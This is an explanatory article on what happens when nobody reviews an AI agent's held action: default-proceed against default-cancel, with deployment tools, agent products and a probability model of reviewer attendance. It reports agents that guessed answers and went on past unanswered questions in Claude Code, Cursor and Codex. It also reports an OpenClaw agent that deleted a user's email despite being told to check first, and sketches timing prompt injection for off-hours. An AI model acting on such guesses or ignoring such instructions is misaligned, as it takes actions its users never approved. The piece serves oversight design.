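# When Nobody Reviews a Held AI Agent Action: Proceed by Default or Cancel by Default

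## What can happen to a held action when nobody answers?

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It may send email, edit files, move money or change customer records. Agents make mistakes, and some of the mistakes are hard to undo, so some systems delay an action after the agent prepares it so that a person can review it before it takes effect. An action waiting in this way is called a *held action*.

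Often nobody reviews a held action because the reviewer is asleep, in a meeting, or looking at another queue. Whoever builds the system has to decide beforehand what it will do then. Two obvious rules are to carry out the action unless someone has objected, or to drop it unless someone has agreed. Both rules are older than AI agents. Engineers who study how people supervise machines have treated them as neighbouring steps on a scale since the 1970s, and software teams choose between them when they release new code.

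### From prepared to executed

Suppose an agent finishes an email to 4,000 customers at 17:55 on a Friday and queues it for sending. The system allows one hour for someone to check it, but the agent's owner, a marketing manager, has gone home.

At 17:55 the email is *prepared*, meaning that its text and list of recipients are fixed. The system does not send it, so it is also *held*. This starts the *waiting period*, the time between when the system holds an action and when it settles the matter without a human answer. If the owner says yes within the hour, the email is *approved*. If the owner says no, it is *refused*. If the owner has not answered by 18:55, it has *expired*. The email is *executed* once it has gone out to 4,000 inboxes.

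Under both *default-proceed* and *default-cancel*, an approved action runs and a refused one does not. The designs differ only in what happens after an action has "expired", meaning that the waiting period ended before anyone approved or refused it. The system then carries out the action under default-proceed and cancels it under default-cancel.

A third arrangement, the indefinite hold, never reaches "expired" at all, because no clock is running. The email waits until a person decides.

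| What the owner does | Default-proceed | Default-cancel | Indefinite hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves at 18:20 | Sent at 18:20 | Sent at 18:20 | Sent at 18:20 |
| Refuses at 18:20 | Never sent | Never sent | Never sent |
| Gives no answer | Sent at 18:55 | Lapses at 18:55 | Still waiting on Monday |

On Friday night, default-cancel and the indefinite hold look the same because no customer has received anything. Both require an *explicit release*, a recorded approval from an authorised person without which the action cannot run. If approval comes on Monday morning, the email has already been cancelled under default-cancel, and someone must have it prepared again. Under an indefinite hold, the same approval sends the message written for Friday, even if it advertises a sale that ended on Sunday.

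Let *a* be the share of held actions that people approve, *r* the share they refuse and *u* the share they leave unanswered, so that *a* + *r* + *u* = 1. Default-proceed executes *a* + *u* and default-cancel executes *a*, so they differ by *u*. The two designs give identical results when reviewers answer everything in time. In a hypothetical case where reviewers approve 70 of 100 held actions, refuse 5 and ignore 25, default-proceed executes 95 and default-cancel 70.

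That sum assumes the shares are fixed, which they probably are not. Under default-proceed, a yes only speeds up what would happen anyway, so a reviewer who is content with the email has little reason to give one. A reviewer who objects needs a *veto*, a recorded no that stops an action that would otherwise run. Under default-cancel, the email is sent only if a reviewer says yes, so one who dislikes it can stop it by not answering. Changing the rule may therefore change how many people answer, as well as what happens when they don't.

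It also makes silence hard to interpret afterwards. *Expiry* means only that the waiting period ended without an answer. An *unattended action* is a held action that nobody looked at before its waiting period ended. The Friday email expired unattended. If the owner had opened it at 18:10, found nothing wrong and not answered, it would still have expired, but it would not have been unattended. A system that records only answers will log both cases identically, so a manager who later counts the expired emails cannot tell how many anyone had read.

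Most of this concerns the *permission prompt*, which asks the user to allow or refuse one specific action. Agents also ask *clarifying questions* about what the user wants, such as whether former customers should get the email too. A system can proceed past an unanswered permission prompt without making anything up, because the email is already written. But if a clarifying question goes unanswered, the agent has to guess the answer to proceed, and the guess becomes part of the action.

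*Approval fatigue* is when people judge requests less carefully as the requests pile up, so they may answer a prompt with little thought. An *automated reviewer* is a separate model or classifier that allows or blocks an agent's action in place of a person. Besides proceeding or cancelling by default, a system can pass the request to a second person or act in a way that it can later reverse.

### The same settings in software deployment

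Software teams face this problem when a new version of a program needs review before release and nobody responds. Their tools let them choose in a configuration file whether the release then proceeds or is cancelled.

CodeDeploy, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) product, installs new versions of programs on servers. In a blue/green deployment, one of its methods, it installs the new version on a second set of servers while the old set continues to serve users. The new version is released when the load balancer, which distributes incoming traffic, starts sending users to the second set. A convenient point for a hold is just before that step, when the new version is installed but nobody is using it yet.

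AWS's reference page for this stage of a release, *DeploymentReadyOption*, lists two values for the actionOnTimeout setting. The first, STOP_DEPLOYMENT, is default-cancel. Traffic stays where it is unless someone starts rerouting it, and if nobody does so within a wait the customer sets in minutes, CodeDeploy changes the deployment's status to Stopped. An engineer who sets the wait to 60 minutes at 17:55 on Friday and goes home will find the deployment stopped on Monday, with users still on the old version.

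With the second value, CONTINUE_DEPLOYMENT, CodeDeploy registers the new servers with the load balancer immediately after installation. Although the name suggests that it would wait an hour and then continue, AWS restricts the wait time to the STOP_DEPLOYMENT option. Reviewers therefore have no time to object, so CONTINUE_DEPLOYMENT neither holds the action nor counts as a delayed default-proceed.

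This mistake is easy to make. AWS's documentation for CloudFormation, its system for describing servers and services in template files, lists the action and the wait time as separate properties, one below the other. A hurried engineer might enter CONTINUE_DEPLOYMENT and 60 minutes and wrongly believe that the team had an hour to intervene.

Argo Rollouts offers a real example of default-proceed. It is a tool for releasing software on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines. Its *Canary Deployment Strategy* describes releases that send a small share of traffic to the new version first, then increase that share in steps. The team can insert a pause between steps. If the pause has a set duration, the rollout continues automatically when the time runs out. Otherwise, the rollout waits until somebody lifts the pause, normally by typing a "promote" command.

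The documentation's sample configuration contains both a timed pause and an indefinite one. The new version gets 10 percent of the traffic, the rollout pauses for an hour, the share rises to 20 percent, and the rollout pauses again with no time limit. If the first pause starts at 17:55 on Friday, when the engineer is on the way home, the share doubles at 18:55 whether or not anyone has checked how the new version is performing. If nobody resumes the rollout, the share then stays at 20 percent all weekend. The same release uses default-proceed for the first pause and an indefinite hold for the second, and the only visible difference in the file is whether a number follows the word "duration".

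A timeout can also be set to the wrong length. Argo Rollouts treats a duration without a unit as seconds, so a team that writes 10 and means minutes gets a ten-second pause. If the action proceeds by default, this mistake removes the review without any error message, because ten seconds is a valid setting. The mistake can't happen with an indefinite hold, which has no duration to set.

During a timed pause, Argo Rollouts can run an analysis in the background and abort the rollout if the analysis fails, so a rollout can be stopped even if nobody reviews it. The team has to configure this analysis, because none runs by default.

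Argo Workflows, a sister tool for running jobs with many steps, has the same pair of settings under the name "suspend". The example job in its documentation runs a build, an "approve" step, a "delay" step and a release. The approve step has no duration and waits for a person to resume the job. The delay step gives a person 20 seconds to intervene, after which the job resumes automatically.

None of these settings lets a team choose between continuing and cancelling when time runs out. CodeDeploy's setting can't continue the deployment after a timeout, and the pause in Argo Rollouts can't cancel the release after one. A team may therefore adopt its deployment tool's default for unanswered holds without ever discussing it. The comparison with agents is limited, though, because a rollout at 10 percent exposes few users and engineers can shift the traffic back. The Friday email reaches all 4,000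 customers at once, and nobody can remove it from their inboxes.

### Approval and veto on the automation scale

The distinction comes from research on undersea vehicles. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects from it. They were particularly interested in semi-autonomous vehicles, where an operator supervises a computer that does part of the work. To address how much of the work the computer should do, they proposed a scale with ten levels. Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated the scale in 2000, and later writers on automation commonly use their version.

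*Automation*, a chapter of the 2003 design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, describes the ten levels in plain words. The list below paraphrases them, numbered from least automation to most.

| Level | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Acts if the person approves |
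| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the system's own logic calls for it |
| 10 | Acts with no human involvement |

Default-proceed is level 6. Default-cancel and the indefinite hold both belong to level 5, which has no time limit. A veto needs a deadline because otherwise the system could never act, whereas an approval can come at any time. The scale leaves open whether level 5 has a time limit, so a designer who adds one must also specify what happens to the request when it expires.

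The step from level 5 to level 6 on the ten-level scale matters much more when the reviewer is absent. A reviewer who is present sees the same email and can stop it at either level, so the difference may be small. With no reviewer, the email at level 5 stays unsent, like a level 4 suggestion that nobody took up. At level 6 it goes out after a delay and the owner learns of it afterwards, as at level 7. The scale ranks systems by how much the machine does when somebody is present to do the rest.

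Later writers have applied the pair to fields where the step matters much more than in marketing. Sharkey's *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (2018) adapts the supervisory-control literature into five levels for weapons. At the third level, a program selects a target and a human must approve it before the attack. At the fourth, the program still selects the target, but the human has only a limited time to veto the attack. If the operator is distracted for that time, the attack doesn't happen at the third level but goes ahead at the fourth.

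Human-factors specialists, who study how people work with technical systems, have names for the two arrangements. Under *management by consent*, the automation cannot act until the operator explicitly agrees. Under *management by exception*, the automation can begin to act on its own, and the operator steps in if something looks wrong. The terms come from aviation, and researchers have since compared the two arrangements in experiments.

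"By exception" has a second sense that can mislead. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance for Human-system Interfaces to Automatic Systems*, modified a scheme by the aviation researcher Charles Billings to define five levels of automation for nuclear power plants. Their "operation by consent" is close to level 5 above. For example, a computerised procedure might run a fixed sequence of steps and then stop for the operator. In their "operation by exception", the automation performs all tasks until it meets specified circumstances, when operators must approve critical decisions rather than simply having a chance to veto them. An agent that answers routine customer email without approval, but needs approval for any message to more than 1,000 people, would operate by exception in this sense. The Friday email would be one of the exceptions, and the agent's designer would still have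 to choose what happens at 18:55. "Default-proceed" and "default-cancel" avoid the ambiguity because they describe only what happens when the time limit expires.

Neither default is the cautious one in every setting. O'Hara and colleagues hold that personnel should in general be in charge of automation and able to stop it, but they accept that automation must sometimes start a critical action when people have failed to. Their example is the scram, the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor, which has to go ahead even if nobody responds because the danger is that the reactor keeps running. By contrast, the FAA's standard advises that for tasks with greater uncertainty and risk, automation should go no further than suggesting a preferred option. That is level 4, one step below acting on approval, so the agent would draft the email and a person would have to send it.

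## What do today's agent products do when the user is silent?

In 2026, what agent products do when the user is silent depends mostly on what the agent has asked. If a permission prompt goes unanswered, they normally refuse the action or keep waiting. But during the year, users of three coding agents, Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, found that the agent had carried on without answers to its clarifying questions. The companies behind Claude Code and Cursor have since changed this behaviour.

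### Unanswered permission prompts

The four documents below all describe or recommend cancelling a held action by default when nobody reviews it. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that people run on their own computers, and two of its manuals cover approvals: *Exec approvals* and *Codex timeouts and turn settlement*. Microsoft's *Chapter 5* is a tutorial for its agent governance toolkit, which developers use to put rules around the agents they build. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* is security guidance for its customers.

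| System | Waiting period | If nobody answers | What can change this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, when it can't reach an approval app | None given | OpenClaw blocks the command | The owner's askFallback setting |
| OpenClaw running on Codex, for delegated calls | 10 minutes | The call fails and the agent's turn continues | Nothing the model writes in the call |
| Microsoft toolkit | 300 seconds in the tutorial | The toolkit denies the action | The developer's timeout settings |
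| AWS guidance | The customer decides | A second reviewer, management or a safe fallback, typically blocking | The customer's own workflow |

OpenClaw can run a command on its owner's real machine only if the owner's policy and a list of commands allowed in advance both permit it and, where the policy requires it, a person approves. The askFallback setting determines what happens when a command needs approval but no app is available to show the prompt. The default is "deny", even if the owner leaves the setting out of the configuration file.

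If the owner chooses "full" instead, OpenClaw allows the command. This is default-proceed without a waiting period, much like CodeDeploy's CONTINUE_DEPLOYMENT. The remaining value, "allowlist", allows only commands on the owner's list. It often has the same effect as "deny", because under the "on-miss" policy OpenClaw generally asks only about commands that are missing from the list, and the fallback then blocks them. "Allowlist" matters more when the owner has OpenClaw ask about every command.

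OpenClaw treats a silent reviewer differently from an unreachable one. If the app is open on the owner's desk while the owner is at lunch, OpenClaw can still display the prompt, so askFallback doesn't apply. The ten-minute window covers the cases where OpenClaw uses OpenAI's Codex to run the agent. If the owner approves the action after the requesting task has closed, the action doesn't run.

OpenClaw also checks that the command that runs is the one that was approved. For commands on a connected machine, it stores the exact command and working directory with the approval request and rejects the run if either has changed. It also tries to detect whether a script file has changed between approval and execution, though this check is best-effort, according to the manual. These checks stop a late approval from releasing a different command, but not an outdated one, such as the Friday email on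 Monday.

Microsoft argues for default-cancel at more length. In its tutorial, the agent may always search documents, may never delete a database, and needs a person's approval to transfer funds or send email. The toolkit queues each approval request, suspends the agent, and treats 300 seconds of silence as a refusal. A developer can change the timeout action to ALLOW, but Microsoft expects this to be rare because an unimportant action would not have needed review.

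Microsoft's argument for cancelling expired requests assumes that the queue contains only important actions. AWS warns that sending every action to a person leads to approval fatigue. If every action is queued, an expired request might be as trivial as renaming a file, and Microsoft's reason for cancelling it would be weaker. The tutorial's sample policy allows any action that no rule mentions, so the agent can write files without review. If a developer misspelled "transfer_funds" in the rule, the agent could move money without asking anyone, and cancelling by default would not prevent it because the system would never hold the transfer.

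AWS lists a missing timeout as a common mistake because the agent stalls indefinitely when reviewers are unavailable. In Step Functions, AWS's service for running multi-step jobs, a job can pause and issue a token, then resume when an approval app returns the token with a yes or a no. The customer sets the time limit and writes the branch that the job follows if time runs out. For agents built on Amazon Bedrock, another AWS service, AWS's guidance is to handle timeouts in the customer's application.

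A wait can also end by accident. AgentCore, an AWS service that hosts agents, ends an agent's session after 15 minutes if the agent stops responding to health checks while it waits for a reviewer. AWS therefore tells developers to run the wait separately from the code that answers those checks.

The waiting periods are short by office standards. If Microsoft's toolkit held the Friday email at 17:55, the request would expire at 18:00, or at 18:05 with a ten-minute window. An owner who said yes at 18:20 would be too late either way. Microsoft describes 300 seconds as the low end for real use, so a team whose reviewers spend afternoons in meetings would need to set a longer wait. The manuals cover only what suppliers ship and advise, not how many customers keep the defaults.

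### Claude Code's 60-second timer

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks clarifying questions through a tool called AskUserQuestion. The agent pauses mid-task and shows a dialog with several options, such as using a test server or the live one. Until July 2026, the dialog closed only when the user answered.

Claude Code version 2.1.198, released on 1 July, changed how the program handled unanswered questions. nocode.tech's *Claude Code Just Auto-Approved Actions While You Were AFK* (2026), an opinion piece, retells developer Olaf Alders's analysis of the program's code. After 60 seconds without a response, the tool sent the model a message saying that the user might be away and that it should proceed using its best judgment. A countdown appeared only in the last 20 seconds, so for the first 40 the dialog looked as if it would wait for an answer. If a user answered part of a multi-part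 question and then left, the timeout submitted the incomplete answers and the model guessed the rest.

Anthropic had not announced the timer. None of the 30 changelog entries for version 2.1.198 or the 24 for 2.1.199 mentioned it, although Anthropic had recorded changes to the same tool in the changelogs of 13 versions. On 2 July a user, Aleksey Nogin, filed a complaint on GitHub, where Anthropic takes bug reports. Within an hour another user had posted the name of an undocumented setting that controlled the timer. The complaint drew 384 thumbs-up reactions and 143 comments.

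Anthropic reversed the default in Claude Code version 2.1.200, which Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.200 to v2.1.201 Major Updates* (2026) dates to 3 July. According to Anthropic's release notes, question dialogs no longer continue automatically unless the user opts into an idle timeout. After the update, a job that used to continue past an unanswered question would stop there by default. Classmethod, an IT company that resells Anthropic's products, advised people with unattended workflows to check how the release affected them.

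The reversal did not end the complaints immediately. *Make Claude Code wait for your answer again* (2026), a blog post of 9 July, reports that Claude Code answered its own questions three times that day while the user was still thinking. The user may not have updated past version 2.1.199, which would explain this, although the post describes the timer as the current default.

The timer never applied to permission prompts or to the dialog in which a user approves the agent's plan. But nocode.tech points out that this exemption did not protect people who had turned permission prompts off. Claude Code has an option that skips all of them, and users can also allow particular commands in advance, including the one that deploys their software. For these users, the question about the test server and the live server might be the last time the agent stopped before a release. If they didn't answer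 within 60 seconds, the agent could choose the live server and deploy.

Thariq Shihipar, the engineer responsible, who maintains the question tool, replied to the criticism on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. He wrote that he had tried the timer because users told him questions were unexpectedly blocking long-running jobs, and that feedback within Anthropic had been good. He apologised for the rollout and said the timer should have been opt-in and listed in the changelog. He said he had not built the tool as a safety gate, but now realised that "it has evolved in that direction for some users".

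Anthropic's way of testing features may explain why the objection surfaced only after release. Willison's *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team* (2026), an edited interview, describes how the team gives new features to Anthropic's employees first and ships the ones that enough of them keep using. One user who replied to Thariq suspected that people outside the company are less equipped for long unsupervised runs. If so, the employees who first tested the timer stood to gain more from it than outside users did.

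The problem he was trying to solve is real. Alders himself wrote in reply that he had walked away from jobs he hoped would run for hours and returned to find that Claude Code had asked a question near the start. Some questions also add little. Cat Wu, who also works on Claude Code, told Willison that users dislike it when the agent finishes two parts of five and asks whether to continue. If a question like that goes unanswered for 60 seconds, the user probably wants the agent to assume a yes.

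Other questions take more than a minute to answer. One user described looking up an answer in product documentation on a second screen, then turning back to find that the agent had moved on. The same user pointed to Superpowers, a popular Claude Code plugin that begins by asking many questions about what the user wants to build. The timer gave every question the same 60 seconds because the tool had no way to mark some as more serious than others.

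Users also disagreed about how much harm a wrong guess can do. One thought the timer was the right default because the models are good enough to choose an option and the user can correct the work later. Others replied that Claude Code doesn't save a version of the project before it continues, so a wrong guess might overwrite unsaved work. An agent managing a remote server may do something irreversible. The case for the timer is therefore much stronger for a first draft of code than for changes to a live system.

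The model decides whether to use the question tool, so a user who relies on questions to prevent a disaster is relying on the model to recognise the danger. Turning off the tool's timer makes the agent wait for an answer once it has asked, but does not make it more likely to ask. Permission prompts are more dependable in this respect because rules outside the model can determine when they appear.

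Anthropic also removed some questions that week. *Week 27 · June 29* (2026), Anthropic's digest of the releases, reports that when background agents finish code work in a separate working copy of a project, they now upload it and open a draft pull request, a proposed change to the code, instead of stopping to ask. The user's silence no longer holds up the work, but the proposal does not become part of the main code until someone merges it.

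The question timer still exists as an option. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout) for waiting for Claude Code*, lists its values as 60 seconds, 5 minutes, 10 minutes and "never", with "never" as the default. Claude Code reads the setting only from a user's personal configuration, so a shared project file can't turn the timer on or off for a whole team. nocode.tech adds that the older, undocumented setting still overrides the new one, so anyone who relied on the old setting in early July should check that it has been removed.

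Accounts differ on what Claude Code does when the time runs out. Tsukuboshi writes that it takes whichever option is selected in the dialog, but in version 2.1.198 the model received a message to use its judgment. The behaviour may have changed between versions. The difference matters to users who want to leave the timer on, because they can see the outcome in advance only if Claude Code takes the selected option.

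### Cursor and Codex

Users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, ran into a similar problem some months earlier. DevinBaillie's *AskQuestion tool can return synthetic skip string with highly variable, unpredictable delay* (2026) is a bug report about a version from April. DevinBaillie had left a question open overnight, and the agent had moved on after about 44 seconds. To find out why, he had the agent ask eight sets of questions over about 15 hours and submitted no answers. All eight expired, after delays ranging from 18 minutes to 3 hours and 17 minutes. The delays for two sets of the same form differed by a factor of more than seven, so the form of the questions did not explain the variation.

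Each time, the agent received a message saying that the user had skipped the questions and that it should continue with the information it had. Deliberately pressing "Skip" would have triggered the same message, so the agent couldn't tell a refusal to answer from an absence. One user was still typing when the questions expired, and his answers never reached the agent. Another woke a sleeping computer and found the questionnaire still on screen, though the agent had already changed files.

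Cursor's staff confirmed a bug in which the connection to Cursor's servers dropped after a period of inactivity and the pending question returned an empty result, which the software treated as a skip. If so, nobody had chosen the waiting period, which would explain why it varied so much. But in another forum thread, *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a staff member described skipping unanswered questions as a default meant to suit most users, and confirmed that users could neither lengthen the timeout nor turn it off. Cursor may have had a deliberate timer as well as the connection bug.

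The fix took several attempts. In *askTool timeout causes incorrect behavior*, a thread about a build from June 2026, staff told a user that they had removed the automatic skip and that the question panel would now wait as long as necessary. The user tested version 3.7.40 by leaving the panel untouched, typing part of an answer, and selecting an option without submitting it. The questions expired in all three tests, and the agent again received the skip message. Staff agreed that this should not have happened and passed the results to their engineers.

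Cursor's staff later said in DevinBaillie's thread that, from version 3.10, the agent keeps waiting for a reply and a question stays open even if the connection drops. They did not add a separate message for timeouts, because a question should now be skipped only when the user chooses to skip it. Cursor therefore holds questions indefinitely, as Claude Code does by default.

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works differently because it can include a timer in the question itself. *Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) explains that Codex asks questions through a tool called request_user_input, with an optional field named autoResolutionMs. If the agent enters a number of milliseconds there, the program that displays the question may settle it after that time. The guide is for users who see a 60-second countdown in Plan mode, after which Codex selects an answer and continues. (Todd Mercer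 is a pen name used by the developer-tools team at Aident, which sells software for connecting agents to other services.)

The model that asks the question can also set how long the user has to answer it. In OpenClaw, the model can't override the ten-minute approval window. Mercer treats Codex's approval prompts for commands, file edits and network requests as a separate mechanism, so the question timer doesn't show that a command runs when its permission prompt goes unanswered.

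As of 31 July 2026, OpenAI's issue tracker still had an open request for a setting to disable Codex's question timer. Codex was then the exception among the three, since Claude Code's timer had been opt-in for four weeks.

### Holds that exist only in the prompt

Without an off switch, Codex users had to find their own ways to make the agent wait. Mercer suggests two. The first is to tell the agent in AGENTS.md, its file of standing instructions, to omit the autoResolutionMs field and not to treat silence as approval. Some users reported that this worked, but others still saw the field. The second is to delete the field with a hook, a small script that Codex runs after the model writes the question and before the user sees it.

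The instruction works only if the model follows it. The hook removes the time limit regardless of what the model writes, although it can fail if the user hasn't marked it as trusted or if a version of Codex bypasses it. In Cursor, DevinBaillie instructed the agent to ignore any reported skip and ask again in an ordinary message. This had worked up to the time of the report, and staff recommended keeping the instruction until they fixed the bug.

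An instruction to wait can also fail when more is at stake than a coding preference. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that an OpenClaw agent had deleted email from her inbox even though she had told it to check with her before acting. Her instruction was text for the model to follow and could not block the delete commands. An approval check enforced outside the model would have blocked each deletion until she approved it. Because the system never held the deletions, neither proceeding by default nor canceling by default could apply.

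## How much does a waiting period protect when nobody is watching?

Under default-proceed, an hour's wait with nobody watching usually protects nobody, because the harmful action still runs an hour later. Under default-cancel, the harmful action lapses at the end of the hour, but so does every harmless action that nobody read. The difference between the two designs depends on how often someone checks the queue, and their benefit also depends on how often checking helps.

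### The sum for a single action

Let *a* now be attendance, the chance that someone looks at a held action before the waiting period ends, instead of the share of actions that people approve. Let *d* be detection, the chance that someone who looks at a harmful action stops it. Assume that everyone who looks also answers, and that reviewers are equally careful under both designs.

Default-proceed stops a harmful action only if someone looks and that person also recognises the harm. The chance of both is *a* × *d*.

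Default-cancel lets a harmful action run only if someone looks at it and approves it anyway, which has a chance of *a*(1 − *d*). Its chance of stopping harm is therefore 1 − *a*(1 − *d*), or 1 − *a* + *ad*. Default-proceed's chance is *ad*, so the difference is 1 − *a*.

So the extra protection from default-cancel equals the unattended share. It doesn't depend on the reviewer's skill, *d*. A team with excellent reviewers and a team with careless ones gain the same amount by switching from default-proceed to default-cancel, provided they look at their queues equally often.

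It is optimistic to assume that everyone who looks at an action also answers. If some reviewers read an action and don't answer, the two designs differ on every unanswered action, including those someone read.

### Ten thousand actions and a one-hour window

Suppose an agent prepares 10,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful, and the system holds each one for an hour. The owner checks the queue every four hours on average, at random times, day or night. The expected number of checks in an hour is 0.25, so the chance of none is e^(−0.25), or about 78 percent. The chance of at least one check, *a*, is therefore about 22 percent.

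Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 13.6 percent of paid testers blocked a dangerous command. This section uses that figure for *d* only as an illustration. Someone reviewing customer emails might do much better.

The owner looks at about 22 of the 100 harmful actions, stops 3 and approves 19. Under default-proceed, the other 97 run. Default-cancel also stops the 78 that the owner didn't look at, for a total of 81 stopped.

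Cancelling by default also drops about 7,700 of the 9,900 harmless actions, even if the owner approves every harmless one they see. Actions expire whether or not they are harmful, so one in a hundred of the expired actions is harmful, the same proportion as in the whole queue. The system therefore discards 99 harmless actions for each harmful one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the actions, since 99 late file renames do far less damage than one fraudulent transfer.

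Now suppose the owner reviews 95 percent of held actions in time. Default-proceed then stops about 13 harmful actions, up from 3, while default-cancel stops about 18, down from 81. Default-cancel now cancels only about 500 harmless actions, but the owner approves 82 harmful ones, up from 19.

In the first case, most of default-cancel's protection came from cancelling actions that nobody had looked at, and that protection shrinks as people keep up with the queue by clicking yes. A manager who judges the approval queue by how few requests expire could easily mistake a fall from 78 percent to 5 percent for success, even though more than four times as many harmful actions get through.

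At full attendance, both designs stop the same share of harmful actions, *d*, which here is 13.6 in 100. That share is the maximum for default-proceed and the minimum for default-cancel. Better reviewers make a large difference when attendance is high. If *d* is 90 percent and attendance is 95 percent, default-proceed stops about 86 harmful actions in 100 and default-cancel stops about 91. With the same reviewers and 22 percent attendance, default-proceed stops only 20.

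### What a longer window adds

An owner who checks every four hours will miss most one-hour windows, so the obvious remedy is a longer window. The table varies the window and keeps the rest of the example the same. The five-minute row matches the 300 seconds in Microsoft's tutorial.

| Waiting period | Chance that someone looks | Harmful actions stopped, default-proceed | Harmful actions stopped, default-cancel | Harmless actions dropped, default-cancel |
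|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 2% | 0.3 | 98 | 9,700 |
| 1 hour | 22% | 3 | 81 | 7,700 |
| 4 hours | 63% | 9 | 45 | 3,600 |
| 12 hours | 95% | 13 | 18 | 490 |
| 24 hours | 99.8% | 14 | 14 | 25 |

Under default-proceed, a longer window can only improve protection, but the gains shrink as the window grows. Extending it from one hour to four stops about six more harmful actions. Extending it from 12 hours to 24 stops less than one more, because by then someone has already reviewed nearly every harmful action that gets through and missed the harm. A 24-hour window also delays each harmless action that nobody reads by a full day.

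Under default-cancel, a longer window lets more useful work through but gives less protection. At five minutes, the system stops 98 percent of harmful actions but also 98 percent of harmless ones, which is not far from switching the agent off. Lengthening the window to let the 9,700 blocked harmless actions through makes protection depend more on *d*. If *d* is low, most of the harmful actions go through too.

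### Nights and weekends

Checking a queue every four hours on average makes 42 checks a week, but a real owner would do most of them during the working day rather than at random times around the clock.

If all 42 checks fall between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. from Monday to Friday, the chance that someone looks within the hour rises to 57 percent for an action held in the middle of the working day and drops to zero at night and on weekends. For an agent that works at all hours, the average chance falls from 22 percent to about 17, although the owner checks as often as before, because the extra workday checks mostly fall on actions the owner would have seen anyway.

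Attendance falls more for longer windows when checks happen only in office hours. With random checks, a 12-hour window gives 95 percent attendance. With the same number of checks in office hours, it gives about 58 percent, because a window that runs from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. contains no working hours. The Friday email would need a window of more than 62 hours to still be open when its owner returned to work on Monday. A clock that counted only working hours would solve that problem. The email held at 17:55 on Friday would use five minutes of its one-hour window before the weekend, and the window would close at 8:55 on Monday. That would be late for a weekend sale, but a person might have read the email by then.

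For the agent's own mistakes, average attendance is a fair guide, since an error is about as likely to occur in a well-attended hour as in a poorly attended one. But an attacker can choose the hour by using *prompt injection*, which means hiding instructions in text the agent will read, such as an incoming email. If the agent reads mail as it arrives, the sender controls when it prepares the harmful action. When the message is sent at 18:05 on Friday, *a* is roughly zero, so default-proceed stops none of these actions and default-cancel stops all of them.

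Default-cancel stops any action that nobody reviews, so the attacker now wants a reviewer to be present rather than absent, and needs that reviewer to approve the action. The best time to attack is therefore a busy hour. Even if a reviewer is always present, the attack in this example succeeds at most 86.4 percent of the time, which is the attacker's lowest success rate under default-proceed.

Real intruders seem to prefer to act when offices are empty. *Nowhere, man* (2026), the security company Sophos' yearly review of break-ins its teams investigated, covers 661 cases up to October 2025. Intruders released 88.10 percent of ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, outside business hours in the victim's time zone, and 78.85 percent of data theft also happened outside those hours.

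These numbers are less striking than they look, because business hours, which Sophos takes as 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. on weekdays, make up only 50 of the week's 168 hours. Intruders who ignored the clock would still strike outside them about 70 percent of the time. Against that baseline, intruders clearly favor off-hours for ransomware, but only modestly for data theft. The preference is clearest late at night. Among 321 attacks whose starting time Sophos could establish, 37.1 percent began between 11 p.m. and 3 a.m., more than twice what an even spread would give. Ransomware attacks were spread almost evenly across the days of the week, with slightly more on Thursdays and Fridays, which suggests that intruders favor nights more than weekends.

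The Sophos cases may also overstate the pattern, because a company whose staff notice an intruder at 2 p.m. and cut off access may never call in investigators. The cases also involved people breaking into networks, mostly at organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees, rather than manipulating agents. I conclude from Sophos only that a designer who expects attacks should base calculations on night-time attendance, which is close to zero for most small teams.

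### When somebody else is watching

So far, only the owner could stop the action. An unwatched delay does protect when other people might discover the problem and stop the action. Let *c* be the chance that they do so before the waiting period ends. Default-proceed then stops a share *c* of the harmful actions that the owner never looked at, and the gap between the two designs shrinks from 1 − *a* to (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*). In the one-hour example, a *c* of 50 percent would raise the number of harmful actions that default-proceed stops from 3 to about 42, without stopping any harmless ones.

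Software developers already use a waiting period of this kind. Most programs depend on *packages*, code that other people publish on public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. An attacker who steals a maintainer's password can publish a malicious version of a popular package, and automated tools may install it in thousands of projects before anyone notices. A *dependency cooldown* is a setting that makes those tools ignore a new version until it has been public for some number of days. After that, the version becomes eligible whether or not anyone at the company has examined it, so the cooldown is effectively default-proceed.

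The case for cooldowns rests largely on a count that the security engineer William Woodruff published in November 2025. Woodruff took ten prominent attacks from 2024 and 2025 and compared how long each attacker had to do damage before someone detected the attack (Brockmeier, 2026, *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up*). That window was shorter than a week for eight of the attacks and shorter than two weeks for nine (Nesbitt, 2026, *package managers need to cool down*). A seven-day cooldown would therefore have kept out eight of the attacks and a 14-day cooldown nine, which fits Woodruff's estimate of an "80-90% reduction in exposure".

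Ten famous attacks are a small sample, but a larger one shows a similar pattern. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reconstructs 12 incidents between 2018 and 2026 in which attackers used stolen credentials to publish 41 malicious releases. The releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time stayed up for more than two and a half days. A strict one-day cooldown would have kept out 36 of the 41, and a seven-day cooldown would have kept out all but one, whose removal time is unknown.

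Given those removal times, a three-day wait would have protected as well as a seven-day one, but a one-hour wait would have missed at least half of the releases. The code editor VS Code delays automatic extension updates by two hours, which Nesbitt considers far too short. That is less than the median removal time for these packages, though extensions come from a different marketplace, where detection may be faster or slower.

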